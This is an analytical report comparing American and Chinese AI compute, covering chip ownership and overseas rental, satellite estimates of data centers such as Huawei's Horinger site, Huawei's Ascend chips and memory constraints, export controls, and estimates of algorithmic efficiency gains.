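The ratios that Pilz and Khan give allow a rough guess. The American lead falls from 11 to 1 by location to 8.1 to 1 by use. If American users have about as much compute as the United States contains, then Chinese users have

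11 / 8.1 ≈ 1.36

times as much as China contains. Roughly a quarter of their compute would then be abroad. With a domestic stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, that would mean about 700,000 more in other countries, or 8% of the rentable supply. The dates don't match, so this is no more than an order of magnitude. It is also sensitive to the assumption about American users. They run a lot of compute abroad too, and if they use more than the United States contains, the Chinese amount abroad must be larger to produce the same ratio.

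Chinese companies own some of the compute they use abroad. For example, most of the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent buy have to stay outside mainland China.

A cloud company may not know who its customer is, because a Chinese company can rent compute through a subsidiary or a middleman. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, like the identity checks that banks make, to learn how China uses compute and gets around the existing rules. The licensing rule that took effect in November 2026 may reveal some of this information and reduce the renting, but its effect depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, predicts that Washington will most likely take a middle course between making deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing its controls.

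### Chips available to one developer

Chip ownership is a very poor measure of how much compute each AI developer can use. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI has mainly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google owns more chips than its AI laboratory can use, because it also needs them for search, advertising and cloud customers.

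Pilz and Khan therefore estimate how much compute each developer can use, regardless of who owns it, and measure it in B300-equivalents. The last column converts their estimates to H100-equivalents at about 2.5 H100s per B300, the ratio Cottier and Bye (2026) give in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

| Developer | B300-equivalents | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
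| OpenAI | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.8 million | 4.5 million |
| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 875,000 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 88,000 |

Seed has about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI or Anthropic, a proportionally smaller gap than the one between China and the United States as a whole. The top five American developers together have ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers, so the four Chinese developers other than Seed must average less than a tenth of their American counterparts' compute. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, has a tenth of Seed's compute and 2% of OpenAI's.

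OpenAI and Anthropic have far more paying customers than the Chinese companies and probably need a larger share of their chips to serve them. The difference in compute left for training may therefore be smaller than the difference in the table.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images make it possible to check some of these totals at single sites. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. An analyst who can identify the cooling units can work back to the power that the computers use and then to the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the two steps as

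IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead).

IT power is the electricity the computers use, excluding cooling. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The overhead in the second formula, usually 1.74, covers the processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip.

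The capacity of a cooling unit depends on its type and on the number and size of its fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity. The method is usually less precise, but Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The worst mistakes come from confusing one type of cooler with another. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

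Cottier and Bye used the method on Huawei's flagship data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers, so those buildings probably contain ordinary servers. In the other two zones, four buildings that look complete have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

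Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Satellite images showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and some showed colored copies of moving fan blades, which appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, because about 76% of the racks in the district were reportedly in use. That leaves 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

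The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's estimated sales four months before each building opened. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs provide 80,000 H100-equivalents and the whole site about 81,000. The 90% range for the site is 36,000 to 141,000.

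Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They estimated Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* had raised its estimate of the Tennessee site's capacity to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%, and even the top of the estimated range for Horinger is less than a tenth of that capacity.

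Colossus 2 alone has more compute than Pilz and Khan estimate ByteDance's Seed has across all its sites. Its rated speed is also about twice the combined rated speed of all 907,000 of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Anthropic and the AI company Reflection also use the site, so only part of its capacity goes to SpaceX's own models.

Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 when the fourth building opens, probably in late December. But Epoch AI projects only 141,000 by early 2028, because it saw just one more building under construction.

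Satellite evidence is better for comparing the largest sites than for estimating national totals. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. The database can easily miss smaller sites, and China may have many of them. Large sites can also be harder to identify from above, because a standard Amazon data center building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

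### Has the gap widened since 2024?

The American lead in compute almost certainly widened in absolute terms between 2024 and 2026, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute probably rose too. Comparing the supercomputer ratios for March 2025 with the 11 to 1 of December 2026 would exaggerate the change, because the methods differ. A trend within one source is more reliable.

In Epoch AI's customs data, the 78% American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 was above the 72% share for the whole period since 2022. If the world's stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, about 38% of the compute in place by the middle of 2026 had arrived in the previous six months. The American share at the end of 2025 was then about

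(72 − 0.38 × 78) / 0.62 ≈ 68%,

so it rose by about four percentage points in half a year. The ownership data point the same way over a longer period. The five largest American owners held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

Smuggling makes China's share harder to track. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, which made up for some of the H20s that China could no longer buy. Counting only legal purchases would therefore exaggerate how far China's share fell in 2025. In 2026 prosecutors disrupted several large smuggling operations, few of the newly permitted H200s reached the mainland, and Huawei was on course to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. China's share of new compute therefore probably fell in 2026, unless smugglers found other routes.

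Even if China had 10% of the world's compute both at the end of 2025 and six months later, the American lead over China grew from about 12 million H100-equivalents to about 20 million, because the world total rose from about 20 million to about 32 million.

The gap in capacity to run AI agents may have grown faster than these totals show. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have faster memory and links to each other. Most of China's own stock is H20s, Ascends and older Nvidia chips, so its companies get much of that improvement only by renting chips abroad or buying smuggled ones.

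## Can China close the hardware gap with its own chips?

China probably can't close the gap before 2030. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to an Epoch AI study of the company updated in September 2026. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its average chip is almost seven times as fast. Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei will add less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The upper end of the study's uncertainty range is 6%.

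Counting chipmakers other than Nvidia and Huawei would probably widen the American lead. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimated that Google's chips alone provided 34% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025. Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, would have provided 12% as much compute as Huawei if it had made 300,000 chips.

### The Ascend 950 and the B300

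Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference when a model processes the user's request. The 950DT has faster memory and suits training and decoding, the stage when the model generates its answer. The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost about $150 million, so it has at most 7,500 chips at a likely price of $20,000 each.

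The power figures in the table come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), which predates the 950.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Speed at 4 bits (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | no 4-bit mode | 2 | 13.5 |
| Speed in H100-equivalents | 0.76 | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 | 288 |
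| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | | 1,200 |

The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4 bits and about five times as fast at 8 bits, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth. It also costs about twice as much, so the two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. A company that needs chips mainly for decoding, which depends on memory bandwidth, might therefore find the 950DT good value. The B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

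The 910C performs about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule and the B300 about 2.1 trillion, so the Huawei chip needs roughly twice as much electricity for the same work.

The 950 is slower than the 910C in H100-equivalents, which is unusual for a new flagship. McGuire saw this in Huawei's plans and suggested that the company was struggling to make advanced chips at home. Epoch AI's more specific explanation is that Huawei made the pieces of silicon smaller so that more of them would work.

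### Lithography and yield

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines whose light has a much longer wavelength. To print fine lines, it has to expose the same layer several times with different patterns. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and can introduce errors.

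SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the 5 to 7 nm level until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density. (Labels such as "7 nm" name generations of processes and no longer measure any part of the chip.) SMIC's process also has extra steps, which make it slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for a similar process at TSMC.

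Yield is the share of dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. If defects fall at random, with D defects per square millimeter on a die of area A, then

yield = e^(−D × A).

In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip has an assumed yield of 70%, and the same defect rate would give an 800 mm² die a yield of only 12%. The same calculation gives a yield of 18% for the 910C's dies, at about 665 mm², and 35% for the 950's, at about 400 mm². The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. SMIC's real yields are secret, but Blablová and Rahman cited reports of less than 50% at 7 nm, compared with 90% at TSMC.

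The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the best case that manufacturing no longer holds Huawei back. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought the 2026 capacity would be enough to make more than 5 million 910Cs that year if Huawei had enough memory for them.

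Whether SMIC's capacity would be enough depends heavily on yield. Making five million 910Cs a year takes 10 million working dies, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At a yield of 50%, Huawei would need about 21,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's capacity. At 18%, it would need 58,000, nearly all of that capacity. But even an 18% yield would allow several times as many chips as Huawei is making, so memory is the tighter limit in 2026.

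### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of short links. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. Chinese buyers stockpiled 13 million stacks before US controls on HBM took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 7 million of those in the final month, according to Patel and colleagues. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in 2026.

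China's main hope for replacing it is the memory maker CXMT. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the H200 and B300. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

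Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT would make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, and that Huawei's total would fall below a million. They were about right on the first point but too low on the second. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips by the source of their memory:

- 750,000 950PRs with slower, cheaper memory, which Chinese companies can make in large amounts
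- 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM.

Huawei avoided part of the shortage by designing the 950PR to work without HBM. As a result, the chip's memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, half that of the 910C. SemiAnalysis had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale. The lower bandwidth matters less in prefill, where the processor does more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

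Huawei's next chip may depend on foreign memory again. ServerNews reported in *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) that the Ascend 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027 with a memory bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, twice that of the H200. McGuire had expected the chip about nine months later. But according to a report by The Information, relayed in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), Huawei has told some customers that the chip will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find that memory themselves.

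One smuggling route exploits a gap in US rules, which ban exports of HBM on its own but judge a finished chip package mainly by its processor. Smugglers have HBM attached to processors too weak for any data center to want, then ship the packages to Hong Kong. Workshops in mainland China melt the solder and remove the memory. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one HBM3E unit had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, most of the chip's likely price. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but Reuters also found that HBM cost several times more through unofficial channels. Huawei and three other Chinese companies have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

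### Software

Developers need software that divides a model's work among thousands of chips and keeps each one busy. Nvidia's software, CUDA, dates from 2007 and has a huge number of users who find and fix its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented.

A test by DeepSeek gives a rough estimate of how much more speed the 910C loses to software and other practical problems than the H100 does. The 910C's rated speed is 76% of the H100's, but it performed only 60% as well, about a fifth less than the rated speeds would suggest. Training a large model is harder still. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

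Huawei has done better with inference. Its engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the release of V4 in April 2026, and the model ran on Ascend systems from the first day. In December, MiniMax said its M4 model on the 950DT produced 1,589 tokens (pieces of words) per second per chip, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300, which contains the B300. M4 saves HBM by moving some of its working data to ordinary storage drives (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*).

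The companies ran different models on the two chips, so this does not show that the chips are equally fast. Software also affects speed. Epoch AI cites measurements in which a GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one software package and 9,228 with another. Still, MiniMax's result suggests that a Chinese developer can make a model cheap to serve on Huawei's chips by designing it around the chips' weaknesses.

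### How Huawei's share can fall while its output rises

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's would therefore change as follows:

- 2026: 0.88 million / 23 million ≈ 4%
- 2028: 1 million / 100 million ≈ 1%.

Huawei's output grows slightly, but Nvidia's grows more than fourfold.

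However, the 2026 percentage also includes chips with foreign HBM or no HBM, while the 2028 percentage includes only chips with Chinese HBM. In 2026, the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. The share that China can sustain with its own HBM therefore doubles between 2026 and 2028, even as Huawei's total share falls. If Huawei also kept making 750,000 950PRs a year, they would add about 0.4 percentage points in 2028.

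For chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI divides the gap into two parts:

Nvidia's output / Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first ratio falls because CXMT is expected to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 a month by the end of 2028, and to waste a smaller share of them. The second rises because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. As memory becomes less scarce, the slowness of each Chinese chip becomes the bigger problem.

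The ninefold figure is uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, its main chip for 2028. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but early reports said 1 TB. With four times as much memory per chip, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would shrink to a little over twofold, and it could build only a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply. The total gap would then be about 25 times, near the low end of Epoch AI's range. The gap is also smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei's share with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

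Forecasts have underestimated Huawei before. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. McGuire treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption for Huawei alone, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But doubling the estimate for 2028 would raise Huawei's share to only 2%. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

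Smuggling could not make up the difference either. If smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Huawei's entire domestic supply, Huawei's share in 2028 would rise to about 11%. Epoch AI estimated that this much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, assuming $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost about $300 billion or more.

### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910Cs so closely that they can work almost like one machine, whereas Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips. At 16 bits, their rated speeds are

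- CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.75 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- Nvidia system with 72 B200s: 72 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

CloudMatrix is 1.8 times as fast, but Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times as much power, so it uses about 2.2 times as much energy per operation. Almost all of that difference comes from the chips, since a B200 is about 2.1 times as energy-efficient as a 910C.

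Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. Huawei's next one, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a fast connection, so data going to a distant chip passes through several shared links, which can become congested. The design suits models made of many small specialist parts, because the software can spread the parts over many chips and keep most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the system handles other work.

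Better connections let Huawei build a faster single machine, but they do not give China more chips. A full SuperPoD has a rated speed of about 4,100 H100-equivalents. Matching Colossus 2, the largest American AI data center, would take about 2.9 million Ascend 950s, nearly twice as many as all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026.

### Stacked-logic chips

Huawei's long-term plan is to get around the limits of lithography by stacking circuits. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor's circuits between two bonded layers of silicon, which fits more transistors in the same area. Huawei is using it first in a 2026 phone chip. The company reports 54% more transistors per square millimeter and either 41% lower power use or a 13% higher clock speed, depending on the settings. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

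The plan suits China because Chinese companies have decades of experience in assembling and packaging chips, and US export rules don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. But an AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. It gives off hundreds of watts of heat instead of about ten, and its larger dies are more likely to contain defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, both layers would work in about half of stacked phone chips but in only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. Manufacturers can avoid some of this loss by testing dies before bonding them.

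Timing is also a problem, because Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack its Feynman chips using TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Feynman would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 137 million for the 2028 Ascend.

### Electricity

China's clearest advantage in hardware is electricity. China generates more than twice as much as the United States and adds capacity much faster, while American developers often wait years for permits and grid connections. Even McGuire, who thinks the United States is far ahead in chips, writes that China equals or surpasses it in electricity generation.

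Ample power makes inefficient chips tolerable. Suppose that China wanted to match Nvidia's 2026 output with 910Cs. It would need

23 million / 0.76 ≈ 30 million chips.

The 30 million chips would draw about 37 gigawatts, at 700 watts each plus Epoch AI's usual allowance of 74% for other server and network equipment. That is roughly three times as much as Nvidia's chips would need, but only about 3% of China's electricity generation. China could probably supply the power, but it could not supply the chips, because 30 million is 20 times Huawei's output for 2026.

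American power shortages can delay the use of chips that companies have already bought, which narrows the gap in working compute. But if half of Nvidia's 2026 chips stood idle for lack of power, the rest would still provide 13 times as much compute as all of Huawei's. China's electricity would matter much more if its companies could import large numbers of chips.

### What H200 exports would add

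Two analyses from December 2025 estimated the effect of such imports, both by authors who favor export controls. McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's later figures support the scale of his estimate, since they give 3 million H200s more than three times the combined rated speed of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The imports would also bring in HBM, the memory that China lacks. Each H200 has six stacks of it, so the shipment would contain 18 million stacks, more than the whole 2024 stockpile.

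*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared how much compute each country would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China, depending on number precision. With unlimited H200 exports, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. The range is wide because the ratio depends on Chinese demand and on whether American developers can use Blackwell's 4-bit mode, which the H200 lacks.

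The starting ratio of 21 to 49 is probably too high. IFP expected China to make only 1% to 2% as much compute as the United States in 2026, but Huawei's output alone is now close to 4% of Nvidia's. Smuggling also continued. The estimate for unlimited exports is less sensitive to these errors because imported chips would make up most of China's new supply.

Both analyses also assumed that Chinese companies would be able to buy the chips, but Beijing held most of them back. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25, worth $2.4 billion according to Reuters, came to roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H200s. That is about 3% of the number in McGuire's scenario and equal to about a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output. The 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

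### Have export controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that the controls had "already largely backfired". Nvidia had a commercial interest in ending them, but there is evidence for his argument. Nvidia had 66% of China's market for AI processors in 2024, and Huang said its share had since dropped to zero. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips also have a strong reason to make their models work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI thinks the faults they find could help Huawei improve its CANN software and future chips, much as American developers have helped Nvidia.

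Supporters of the controls reply that China would be building its own chip industry anyway. Patel and colleagues point out that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls, and Blablová and Rahman note that a 2017 government plan already listed hardware as a weakness. IFP adds that Beijing can guarantee customers for Chinese chips by restricting foreign ones. In 2026, Washington allowed sales of the H200, but Beijing kept most of its protection for Chinese chipmakers in place, which supports their argument.

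Export controls on finished chips send Huawei customers it might not otherwise have, but controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit how many of them it can supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that without the HBM shortage, Huawei could have made several times as many chips in 2026. As long as Huawei can't fill its orders, imported chips would mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Ascends. Huang's argument will be stronger if Chinese memory production grows enough for Huawei to meet demand, because Nvidia would then be competing for the sales that pay for Huawei's next chips.

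## How much compute can better algorithms replace?

Chinese developers will probably stay short of chips until at least 2030, so they need to get more out of each operation. Developers everywhere have been doing that quickly. Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, with several near threefold. Most of these gains are available to both countries, so they don't cancel a shortage of chips, but they do shorten the delay it causes. When everyone's methods improve faster, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of fewer months.

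### A scaling law for 231 models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as it grows and sees more text:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other letters are constants. Ho and his coauthors then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing the parameters and training text by certain percentages each year, compounded. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text, and found the constants and yearly percentages that best matched the recorded losses.

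By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Over a year that is

2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7,

which people usually round to threefold. The 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains of 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives this range, rounded to 2 to 6. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do to the model afterward.

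The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that estimates can be far off when this is false. If developers with the best algorithms don't use large datasets because they are already ahead, data looks less useful than it is, and the method wrongly attributes some of its effect to the passage of time. In one simulation, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 93%. When the developers with the best algorithms also had the most data, it was estimated at 16.5%.

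Whitfill also points to a possible problem with the 2024 paper's results. The paper put the exponent β at about 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. By a rough argument, that would mean the paper overstated the growth rate ninefold, and its estimate would fall from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year. He cautions that the two figures could differ for many other reasons, and the paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

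### Faster estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the problem by using families of models. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so the differences within a generation show what compute alone contributes. On the capability scale that underlies the ECI, a model gained 0.168 units each time its training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The best models also gained 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. Converting that gain into compute gives

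e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6,

or sixfold progress a year. Only three Llama generations had enough data, with four models each, and they disagree. Llama 2 alone implies fourfold progress and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. The full range of uncertainty runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

A simpler method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and see how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this for 2023 to 2025 with scores from the Artificial Analysis index. The median rate of decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These rates measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, which matters more to a follower than to a leader. They include savings from distillation and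 are noisy because each trend line is based on a handful of models.

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is a tenfold gain in compute efficiency each year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day.

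The falling price of using models gives a lower figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the comparison to open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, it attributed about a threefold annual drop to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this matches the pre-training estimate and takes that as a sign that both are about right. The match is only modest support, since reducing the compute needed to run a model is different from reducing the compute needed to train it.

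### Reasoning training and better data

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from methods applied after pre-training, which the threefold estimate does not cover. Developers began to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three sets of science and mathematics questions. This is a one-time gain on subjects that suit the method, and the longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive to produce.

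Data is the other large source of compute savings. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different pairings. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The newer collections are much larger, and their makers filter them with software that predicts which pages will help a model learn.

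Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so they overlap. The 15-fold gain is far below the 729-fold gain that threefold progress a year would produce. Patel and Han suggest several reasons for the difference, including the small size of their models, which used at most 10¹⁹ operations. Clean data may also help large models less, since they have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

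Data seems to matter at least as much after pre-training. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains at that stage to better practice tasks and environments, with no new algorithms. "Algorithmic progress" is therefore a misleading name for much of what these studies measure. Some of it comes from spending on data, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

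### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates so far express a year's progress as a single multiplier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the multiplier depends heavily on how much compute a developer has. The team first measured the contribution of well-known innovations by removing them one at a time from a small modern model. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The 2024 estimate implies a total gain of 22,000-fold by 2023, so these innovations accounted for very little of it.

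They found much of the rest by training models of different sizes. The Transformer, a network design Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced the older LSTM. To reach an easy target, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a harder target, which took more compute with either design, it needed 29 times less. Extending the two curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain.

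A second innovation also grows with scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Google DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found in 2022 that the amount of text should grow just as fast. The older advice did little harm to small models but wasted more and more compute as models grew, so correcting it was worth 3.7-fold by 2023. Everything else that Gundlach and his coauthors counted added 2.6-fold:

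352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

That comes to about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For a model with only 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions gave a total gain of about 20-fold. Developers with more compute gained far more from the same published ideas.

The weak point is the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10²² operations, about five orders of magnitude more. If the curves bend in between, the figure of 352 could be badly wrong. The study also did not test data or training after 2023. Some evidence, though from small models, suggests that reinforcement learning favors scale too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

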